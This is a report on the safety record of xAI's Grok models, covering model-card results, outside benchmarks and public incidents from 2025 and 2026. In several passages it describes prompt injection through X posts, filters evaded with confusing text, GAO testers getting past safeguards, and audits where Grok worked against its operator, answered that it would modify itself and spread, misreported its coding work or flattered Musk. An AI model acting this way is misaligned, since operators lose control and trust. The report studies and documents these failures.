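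**Biology.** Every flagship model since Grok 4 has scored at least twice as high as expert virologists on the virology test, which xAI runs with its safeguards removed. Safety therefore depends on filters and refusals, and the Grok 4.1 card has the most informative figures on them. The input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. When testers added text designed to confuse the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. xAI's limit at the time was 5%, so the filter met it only when that text was absent. The model might have refused some of the questions the filter missed, but xAI didn't report how many got past both.

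By August 2026, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's main biology and chemistry sets, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). In a harder set, where the requests are not malicious but the answers could contribute to a weapon, it refused 90.7% of the most sensitive questions, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5.

In 2025, xAI justified its light safeguards against hacking by pointing out that Grok was worse at it than a human professional. For Grok 4.20, it argued instead that the model was no better at hacking than the best model available and so added little risk. Any developer slightly behind the leader could make that argument, however dangerous the leading model became. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 each reproduced about four in five of the known software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, close to the best rival models.

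Safeguards against hacking did get stronger. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of risky requests on xAI's HackerBench, Grok 4.6 with 6.9% and Grok 4.7 with 3.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7% when xAI tested it for the Grok 4.6 card. Deutscher reported xAI's claim that Grok 4.7 had set records on HackerBench and on LatchBio's biology test. The decline across Grok models is informative if the test stayed the same, but the comparison with rivals is less informative because xAI decides which requests a model should refuse and uses HackerBench to adjust its own safeguards.

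### What the longer cards gained and lost

The Grok 4 card is seven pages long and mostly about safety. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 pages of performance results, from legal work to chip design, and then 11 pages on safety. xAI states that the card's primary purpose is to show where the model is most useful, so it is partly promotional. Its safety pages still contain more than the 2025 cards did, with separate results for child safety, self-harm and long conversations. They also show Grok 4.5 and 4.6 side by side, so readers can see what got worse. For example, failures on self-harm rose from 0.50% to 0.84%.

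xAI also dropped tests, and the losses matter more than the gains in some areas. Neither the Grok 4.5 nor the Grok 4.6 card has a result for AgentDojo or AgentHarm. xAI sells these models mainly for coding and office work, in which they read other people's documents and act on a user's behalf. Its last published score for that situation was a hijacking rate of one in three. It may have fixed the problem and neglected to say so, but a company with a good new number would normally print it.

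The alignment audit disappeared as well. For Grok 4.20, xAI had adapted an Anthropic tool in which one AI system invents scenarios that put pressure on another and records what it does. In the audit, Grok 4.20 worked against its operator in 14% of scenarios designed to provoke it, such as one in which the operator was about to flood a village on purpose, compared with 23% for Grok 4. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's rate of helping was 32%, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.20 said that it might be in a test in 9% of cases, and xAI conceded that the model could suspect this more often without saying so. When asked what it would do if it had no duties, the model described modifying itself, increasing its intelligence and spreading. Such answers are weak evidence about what a model would do, but the audit was the closest xAI had come to testing for loss of control.

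One test in the Grok 4.5 card, FalseClaimBench, partly filled that gap. It compares what a coding agent reports having done with the actual state of the files, so it comes much closer than the mammoth story to measuring the honesty that supervisors need. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The Grok 4.6 card does not include the test.

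### Risks without a published test

Several risks that xAI recognises have little or no testing behind them in the cards:

- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** xAI declined to test what Grok 4 could do, for the reasons in its framework. The 2026 cards include refusal tests on the subject, but still no measure of capability.
- **Manipulation.** Until April 2026, xAI used a game in which Grok tries to trick a weak model into saying a code word. It called the game "particularly simple". The June 2026 framework made manipulation one of four main risks, and the next two cards had no persuasion test at all.
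- **Loss of control.** The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards cover honesty under pressure and sycophancy, but not sabotage or behaviour that changes when a model suspects a test.
- **Automated AI research.** xAI measures how well Grok can do its engineers' work and presents the result as a benefit. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up its own software, and three of its changes went into use. The company sets no level at which this ability would call for more safeguards.
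- **Public replies on X.** xAI tested Grok 4 through its website and API. When it published the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it had not yet added either model to X. No card has separate results for the account whose replies everyone can read.

The cards also cover only the text Grok writes. The Grok 4.20 card includes no tests of images, although the model could use xAI's image generator.

### Outside testers before release

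xAI has mentioned outside safety testers for three models and never left a name in the final text. For Grok 4 it cited third-party tests of hacking ability. The first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to AI Lab Watch. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the date on the card, but kept the conclusion that it had drawn from the tests. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an agreement about publicity. Readers were left with a reassuring claim and no way to ask its supposed source.

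The Grok 4.20 card has the clearest statement that outsiders had early access. They tested an early snapshot for refusals, deception and scheming, so their findings, which xAI did not publish, may not hold for the finished model. For Grok 4.6, xAI gave outside evaluators a version without safeguards and wrote that they had confirmed xAI's own results on hacking, but it did not say when they did the work. The companies xAI thanks in the Grok 4.6 card mostly ran performance benchmarks, though Scale AI ran the refusal test for nuclear and radiological requests.

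None of this shows that an outsider has ever been able to delay a Grok release. But the arrangement is better than it was in the autumn of 2025, when the cards for three models in a row mentioned no outside safety testing.

### How far to trust a company's report on itself

A developer that writes its own model card chooses the tests, the model version, the grading and which results to publish. Unflattering figures are therefore the most believable. xAI had no reason to invent a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, a hijacking rate of 33% or an error in its own refusal tests, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Flattering figures need more support, and they are most credible when outsiders can repeat the test, as they can with the original version of MASK.

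Besides bias, xAI's model cards contain careless errors. The Grok 4.20 card says the model did worse than human experts on a set of genetic cloning problems, but a table in the same card shows the model ahead, 67% to 60%. The sentence had been true of Grok 4.1, and someone evidently copied it. Six days after publishing the Grok 4.5 card, xAI revised it and changed the model's score on a search test from 85.3% to 38.4%. The new number was the model's score on an unrelated database test, and the August card went back to 85.3%.

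That mistake was harmless, but another change in the same revision was not. SpaceXAI first said that it had run two tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with safeguards on, then said in the revision that safeguards had been off. The scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, did not change. Scores with safeguards off show what the model knows, but the same scores with safeguards on would mean that customers could get those answers.

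xAI concluded from the biology results that Grok 4.5 was "sub-threshold", and a month later that Grok 4.6 was below the thresholds in its framework. The public framework has no such numbers. xAI's draft of February 2025 did, and its example limit for the virology test was 15%, though probably with safeguards on. A reader can see that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% and that xAI found this acceptable, but not what score it would have found unacceptable.

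Even an accurate card can go out of date quickly, because xAI can change a model's safeguards after launch. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* found that the version customers used after launch was much better at refusing disguised biological requests than the versions LatchBio had tested earlier. xAI publicised that result on its website. The safeguards improved in this case, but a card dated on launch day would not show it if they had become weaker.

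## Tests of Grok models by outside researchers

xAI chose the tests in its model cards, so results from outsiders are a useful check on them. The most informative outside tests put Grok and its rivals through the same procedure, because a score means little until a reader knows what other models get. Anyone who pays for API access can run such a test without waiting for xAI to cooperate.

### General safety benchmarks

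The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) brings together scores from several benchmarks as they stood in May 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists results for Grok 4.3 and seven rivals on three broad collections of tests:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination.
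- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 test prompts in 314 categories of risk, based on government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that a model properly refused.
- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
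|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Grok tied for fourth among eight models on HELM Safety and for sixth on AIR-Bench. TrustLLM hardly separates the models, since seven of them scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

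Grok probably did better on HELM Safety than its tie with Gemini suggests. One of the five tests, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, and only an exact match with the expected answer counts. Gemini scored 0.00 on it, which is far worse than guessing and almost certainly reflects the format of its answers. Gemini's published average equals the mean of its other four scores, so the zero was evidently left out. Grok's average includes a poor BBQ score of 0.63. Without BBQ, Grok would average about 0.94, well ahead of Gemini and just behind Claude at 0.96. Grok also scored 0.96 on XSTest, and only Qwen scored higher. XSTest checks that a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous.

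On AIR-Bench, Grok's weakest area was harmful content. It properly refused 70% of those requests, and only Mistral's model did worse. In the category that includes cyberattacks, Grok refused 78%, slightly more than Claude.

These figures look much worse than xAI's own. The company had reported that Grok 4.20, the previous model, answered 0% of harmful requests. But the results are for different models, and the tests use different definitions of harm. xAI's test covers only requests that show clear intent to commit a serious crime. AIR-Bench also covers defamation, surveillance and invasions of privacy, which xAI may be willing to let Grok help with. A model could therefore follow xAI's policy perfectly and still fail much of AIR-Bench.

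A high score also does not prove that a developer was careful. Alibaba's model had the best result on HELM Safety and Z.ai's had the best on AIR-Bench, yet the Future of Life Institute found that neither company had published a safety framework. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM 5, the version before the one in the table. A developer can earn a high score by training its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in public benchmarks, without investigating how people could misuse it.

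### Hijacking, dangerous biology and lying

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a dashboard of six more specialised tests. Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, is one of its authors, so any results that favour Grok deserve close scrutiny. However, favouritism would be hard to hide because other researchers can repeat several of the tests, and the dashboard also includes one of Grok's worst results in outside testing.

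The Future of Life Institute retrieved these figures on 15 May 2026. All are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Successful attacks on agents | Hazardous virology questions answered | Dishonesty (MASK) | Harmful acts in text games | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
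| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | Not available | 99.5 | 38.5 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 32.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

The other two tests measure overconfidence on expert questions and deception in text-based games. Grok was close to GPT-5.5 on both. Overall, Grok came third, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It would still be third without its unusually good score for harm in text games.

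The virology result is the most encouraging for xAI. The test uses questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that experts judged too dangerous to answer. Grok answered fewer than half, about as many as Claude, while five of the other models answered nearly all. This suggests that the biology filters xAI describes in its model cards have a real effect.

Even so, 43.9% is almost nine times the 5% limit that xAI applied at the time to its own set of restricted questions. Because the question sets differ, this result does not show that the model breached xAI's limit, and the two groups of experts may have had different standards for which questions to restrict. But someone planning an attack could ask questions from either set, so xAI's limit was less reassuring than it sounded. Besides refusals, a developer can guard against misuse by monitoring or restricting the accounts of people who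 ask suspicious questions, which a test like this would not detect.

Grok's weak point was attacks on AI agents. The test measures how often attackers can make an agent leak confidential information or break its instructions, and nine in ten attempts on Grok succeeded. Attacks on Claude and GPT-5.5 succeeded less than half as often, though those models were also far from safe. xAI's own last figure, from a similar test, was 33% for Grok 4.20. The tests use different attacks, so comparing the two figures can't show whether Grok got worse. Both show that Grok was easy to hijack in the spring of 2026, while xAI was turning it into a tool for coding and office work.

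Grok lied in 48.3% of cases on the honesty benchmark MASK, just within the 50% limit that xAI still had at the time. Five of its seven rivals stayed under 40%, and three of those under 20%, so a much stricter limit would have been achievable.

xAI later reported 0.67% for Grok 4.5 under its new grading rule. If the fall from 48.3% in May to 0.67% in July were all real progress, Grok would have gone from sixth of eight models in the outside test to far ahead of the best one in about two months. More likely, the new grading accounts for much of the fall.

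### Antisemitism and extremism

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model will do something harmful on request. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, examined whether chatbots recognise and rebut hateful ideas. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots between August and October 2025. Grok 4 was then xAI's flagship model.

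The chats covered 37 subjects under three headings: anti-Jewish ideas, anti-Zionist ideas and extremism. Researchers put survey questions and open-ended prompts to each chatbot, held longer conversations with it, and had it summarise documents and interpret images. They tried to behave like ordinary users, and both people and AI systems graded the answers. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives the scores out of 100:

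| Chatbot | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

A chatbot could lose marks for summarising a hateful document accurately without adding a warning, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. The six chatbots did worst, on average, at summarising documents. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, so the score depends partly on ADL's view. But ADL applied the same view to all six chatbots, so it could explain Grok's last place only if it lowered Grok's score much more than the others'.

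The timing of ADL's tests counts against xAI, because they began the month after Grok publicly praised Adolf Hitler, when the company had strong reason to work on this problem. The model cards xAI published during those months would not have revealed such a weakness. Their refusal tests covered serious crimes, and their political bias test compared Grok's tone when answering mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives.

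### Young users

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Its testers used accounts for people aged 13 to 17 and tried the phone app, the website and the Grok account on X, with free and paid plans. The nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gave Grok the worst rating, "unacceptable", on seven of eight principles and "high risk" on the other, the use of personal data.

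Many of the problems were in the product around the model. The website did not check users' ages. The app asked for a date of birth but accepted any answer, so a teenager who claimed to be an adult could use sexual companion characters and a "Conspiracy Mode". Grok did not become more careful when a user mentioned school or parents. The companions sent notifications inviting users back and unlocked new clothing for those who kept a daily streak.

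Giving an honest age did not solve the problem. With Kids Mode on, testers still got sexualised images and insulting jokes, and in long conversations the companion meant for teenagers moved into adult sexual content. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok offered a theory about government surveillance instead of suggesting help. The testers also found that Grok still made revealing images of real people after xAI restricted the feature on 15 January.

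The assessment doesn't include the number of prompts or a failure rate, so a reader cannot tell how often Grok behaved this way. It also doesn't cover any rival product or identify the model version. But the testers used Grok as a teenager would, without sophisticated tricks, and saw features that researchers miss when they test a model through the API. The assessment is also better evidence about caution than most benchmark scores, because a shortage of money cannot explain why xAI didn't ask website visitors for their age, which costs almost nothing.

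Grok ranks better in a more controlled study, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which uses 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Some are written as if by a lonely or unwell child, and others as if by someone who wants to exploit a child. The researchers ran the whole set three times on seven models and measured the share of unacceptable answers.

Grok 4.1 Fast failed on about 33% of the prompts, a rate similar to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 58%, although its successor, GPT-5.5, did much better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3%. This put Grok in the middle, though the benchmark measures how often a model fails, not how bad each failure is. Grok did especially badly on mental illness and emotional dependence, and the researchers noticed that it readily joined in risky role-play. Common Sense Media had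 found the same weaknesses in the app.

Three AI models graded the answers, and Claude Opus 4.6's grades counted for 70% of the combined grade. This may have raised the Claude models' scores, if models give higher grades to answers that resemble their own. The combined grades agreed with parents' grades about as often as parents agreed with one another, which limits how wrong they can be. All the prompts were single messages in English, so the study could not detect the gradual drift that Common Sense Media found in long conversations.

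### Which version of Grok the scores describe

These results go out of date quickly. xAI has released three flagship models since Grok 4.3, and ADL's tests ended before Grok 4.1 came out. Grok 4.1 Fast was already old when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues published their results in June 2026. A model's safeguards can also change without a new release, as Grok 4.6's did. The outside results are therefore much better evidence of what xAI was willing to release in 2025 and early 2026 than of what Grok is like now.

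Test results also depend on how researchers reach the model. xAI wrote in its Grok 4 model card that adding the refusal policy to the system prompt greatly reduced the share of harmful requests that Grok answered. Researchers who test Grok without that policy may find it more dangerous than it is in the app. An API test can also miss problems. Common Sense Media found Grok's account on X more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app, and no benchmark in this section has a separate score for that account.

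Public replies on X also involve more people than a benchmark does. In one exchange collected in *@GrokSet* (2026), a user posted condolences after deadly rains in Nepal, and another user told Grok to translate the post in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. Grok did. The result would have been a tasteless joke in a private chat, but on X it appeared in the same thread as the original post, whose author had not asked for it.

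### Government tests and outside access

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. The GAO found that all four gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Testers got past the safeguards and obtained a feasible attack plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

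The results do not allow a ranking. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that the GAO randomly gave each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and labelled the results A to D. The summary does not identify which letter is Grok. The test still shows that Grok's safeguards failed against determined people, and so did those of companies with a much longer record of safety work.

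At about the same time, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 answered only 1% of harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks. Both results can be true, because xAI ran a fixed set of attacks once, whereas the GAO's testers could spend hours changing their approach and needed only one success. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap on the AILuminate benchmark, where several leading models earned good ratings in ordinary use but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

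Specialised government institutes could test Grok more thoroughly, but they have said little about it in public. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had assessed Grok for harms before its launch. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute regularly tests models from leading developers but does not give a running commentary on which ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Parallel Parliament also records that he gave much the same answer to a second question in March. The British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested and that protection varied between companies, but it did not say how Grok compared.

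The institutes sometimes publish results for a named model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the UK institute's results for an OpenAI model. The British and American institutes also jointly assessed a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). No equivalent for a Grok model is publicly known.

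In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate xAI's models before release. xAI has released three flagship Grok models since then, and its model cards for the first two do not mention the centre by name. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risks, so xAI has to disclose something about the evaluators' work, but perhaps not their names.

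xAI gives independent researchers little incentive to report ways around Grok's safeguards. It pays up to $20,000 for serious security flaws in its software, but the Future of Life Institute found that the reward programme explicitly excludes model behaviour. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably defeats its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, amounts xAI could easily afford.

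## Grok's text failures in public use, and their causes

Benchmarks don't cover the Grok account on X, so most of what outsiders know about its safety comes from ordinary use. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to the account, with its replies, from March to May 2025. In more than half, users asked for information or a check on a claim, and 38% of the exchanges involved politics. A typical reply reached few people besides the user who requested it. The study also cites another team's finding that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time.

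Everyday mistakes like these may mislead more people than any scandal, but nobody can trace most of them to a decision at xAI. The scandals are better evidence of how careful xAI is, because the company usually gave a cause and promised a remedy. If the remedy was adequate, the next failure should have had a different cause.

### February 2025: protecting Musk and Trump

Less than a week after Grok 3 launched, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and read the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

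Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He thought the system was working as it should, because xAI let people read its prompts.

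Openness helped, since users caught the edit by reading it. But one employee was able to change what Grok told everyone without a second person's approval. Software companies commonly require a colleague to review and approve a change before it goes live, and this review can take only minutes.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk and President Trump had promoted. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, the reply did not mention baseball (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok returned to normal after a few hours.

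xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. By this time the company did have a review process, but whoever made the change had got round it. xAI did not explain how, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out, and it never published the altered prompt. The same month, Grok expressed doubt that Nazi Germany had murdered six million Jews, and xAI blamed that on the unauthorised change too.

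This time xAI promised to do more than reverse the change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

### July 2025: "MechaHitler"

The next failure came less than two months later. Times are for the US Pacific coast.

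| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it |
| 4 July | Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | New lines in the prompt encouraged politically incorrect claims and distrust of the media |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. | A separate software update went live |
| 8 July, morning | xAI noticed bad replies and began to investigate |
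| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | xAI switched off Grok's replies on X |
| 11 July | xAI apologised and explained the failure |

On 8 July, Grok claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot and linked her to an X account with the surname Steinberg, which had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It then suggested that people with such surnames were behind anti-white hatred. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with this supposed hatred, Grok named Hitler. In other posts it called itself "MechaHitler", and users got it to write violent rape stories. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what seemed to be the video the screenshot came from, online from 2021, and the account appeared to have nothing to do with the woman.

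xAI traced the failure to the update of 7 July, which had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI held responsible after removing instructions one at a time and testing the effect. They told Grok:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
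- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

### How a few lines changed the replies

None of those lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They could still produce antisemitic posts because of the way Grok answers on X, where no employee reads a reply before it appears:

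1. A user mentions Grok's account in a thread, and xAI's software collects the posts there.
2. The software combines them with the system prompt, so the model receives the company's instructions and strangers' posts as one long text.
3. The model writes a reply that fits the whole text. Its training gives the system prompt priority, but the posts influence the reply too.
4. The software publishes the reply in the thread.
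5. The next time somebody mentions Grok there, the text it receives can include its own earlier reply.

Suppose several people in a thread are mocking someone with a Jewish surname. A model with ordinary instructions would probably object or decline to join in. The line about tone pushes Grok to match the mockery instead. A refusal is not very engaging, and because Grok must not repeat what others have written, it has to add something of its own, which in that thread may well be a new insult. The permission to offend weakens whatever restraint remains. Once Grok has posted one hateful reply, the thread contains more hatred for its next reply to match.

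A prompt change also affects every thread at once. On 8 July neo-Nazi accounts noticed the early posts and began asking for worse ones.

xAI's account was close to this. It wrote that the lines had made Grok favour engaging replies over its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Musk's version was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That cannot be the whole explanation. In an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified", because Grok itself had introduced the antisemitism in one widely shared thread.

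Others suspected the lines that xAI had added on 6 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) initially thought they were the root of the problem, and they may have combined with the old ones to cause it. xAI evidently believed its own diagnosis. It deleted the line about politically incorrect claims after the failure but had added a similar one by 12 July, according to the edits collected in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026).

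Two experiments support the point that small edits have large effects. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) took Grok 4's published prompt and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian outlook. They asked the model the same general questions under both prompts, converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and checked whether the two sets of answers differed more than chance would explain. Their test flagged all 37 comparisons in which they had changed the prompt and none of the 13 in which they had not. The test doesn't distinguish harmful changes from trivial ones, but xAI or an outsider could run a similar test after every edit.

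The New York Times tested xAI's actual edits to Grok's prompt and found that by 11 July they had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, The Decoder reported. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A prompt can therefore shift a model's politics in days without retraining, but it does not fully override what the model learned in training.

Ian Bicking, a software developer whom Willison quotes, argued that the deeper fault behind the July failure lay in how xAI had trained Grok, because a small change of prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. He offered no test of those models, but his reasoning is sound. If a model's good behaviour depends on a few lines of text, a mistake in those lines can cause a public failure.

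xAI also had warnings that text on X could steer Grok. In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported several such weaknesses to the company and answered its questions about them for weeks, but xAI closed every report as merely "informational". In February 2025 another user posted hidden instructions on X beside a made-up word. Anyone who then put that word in a question to Grok got a haiku advertising a website. Those were deliberate attacks, whereas in July the company's own instructions told the model to follow the tone of strangers' posts.

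The weakness also appears in milder form in the *@GrokSet* collection, which covers March to October 2025. Its automatic filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Most were replies to users who asked Grok to play a character or who swore at it and got the same tone back. The filter found no attacks on anyone's identity, although the July posts plainly were such attacks. Deleted posts are probably missing from the collection, so the true rate was higher.

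### The May promises in July

The three remedies from May were all supposed to be in place by July.

Publishing the prompts revealed only some of the risky changes. Reporters noticed the new line about politically incorrect claims by 7 July, a day before the worst posts. But Willison found that the lines xAI eventually blamed had never appeared in its public collection. xAI updated that collection by hand, and software could add text to the live prompt that the public never saw. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

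The promised review did not stop the failure either. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so either someone approved it or the review did not cover code that could alter the prompt. xAI said it normally tests the account and simulates attacks on it before releasing changes. A test with a few hateful threads would very likely have exposed the problem, because xAI later used such a test to confirm its repair.

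Monitoring led to a shutdown, but not until 16 hours after the update. This was slow, given that Grok can answer in seconds. xAI noticed the replies in the morning and switched the account off at about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong.

xAI then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the software that assembled the prompt, and added more checks before release. No outbreak of antisemitism on that scale has followed, so these repairs may have worked where the earlier ones failed. They did not prevent other failures.

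### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown and without a model card. Within a day, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, for instance, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gives the company's explanation for a failure that, this time, did not come from a bad instruction. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it should align itself with xAI because xAI had made it. It therefore searched for what Musk had said.

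A second fault came from the July scandal. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier failure and answered "MechaHitler". Grok could still find the original posts through search, even though they had been deleted.

By 15 July, xAI had instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok, and to distrust outside sources about its own identity. The company made this correction quickly and publicly, but it had found both faults only after release. It could have found them earlier by asking the chatbot for its name and its opinion on a few controversial subjects.

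### The companion characters

Later in July, xAI introduced companions, animated characters that talk with users in the app. In August, 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind several of its personas, including a doctor, a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime character. Another was a "crazy conspiracist" whose instructions gave it "wild conspiracy theories about anything and everything" and told it to convince users that a secret group controls the world.

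xAI intended the behaviour the prompts produced, though their exposure may have been an accident. An adult who picks a conspiracist persona for fun knows roughly what to expect, and the risk is lower than when a supposed fact-checker repeats the same theory. That defence is weaker for a therapist persona and for companions that encourage emotional attachment. It also depends on keeping children out, which xAI was still not doing effectively when Common Sense Media tested the app that winter.

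### Flattery of Musk

On 20 November 2025, three days after the release of Grok 4.1, users noticed that Grok was giving Musk absurd praise. Its replies described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked his mind among the greatest in history. Many of the replies soon disappeared. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying these things.

Some users did set out to get ridiculous answers, but others asked plain questions, such as which of two men was fitter. A model should answer those honestly even when the person asking hopes for a joke. Musk's explanation also resembled the one he gave in July, which turned out to be incomplete.

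The July instruction to ignore Musk's opinions had not prevented this, perhaps because it dealt with Musk's beliefs and not with how Grok should judge him. xAI's published tests would not have caught it either. In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI measured sycophancy as agreement with a user's wrong hints, so a model that favoured the company's owner could still pass.

### July 2026: Grok Build's uploads

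A year after the Hitler posts, and a month after SpaceX's stock listing, xAI had a serious failure outside X. Grok Build, its coding tool, runs on a programmer's computer and sends the model the files it needs for a task. On 12 July 2026 a researcher known as cereblab published an analysis of the tool's network traffic, showing that it also copied whole projects to storage xAI rented from Google.

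In one test, the project held 12 gigabytes of files that the model never read. Grok Build exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model but sent 5.1 gigabytes to xAI's storage, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026). The uploads included each project's full history of changes, in which old passwords often survive. The researcher recovered one file that the tool had been told not to open. Noqta (2026) adds that the tool uploaded data even when the user only asked the model to reply "OK". One person who had started the tool in their home directory said it uploaded their password database, documents and photos. xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

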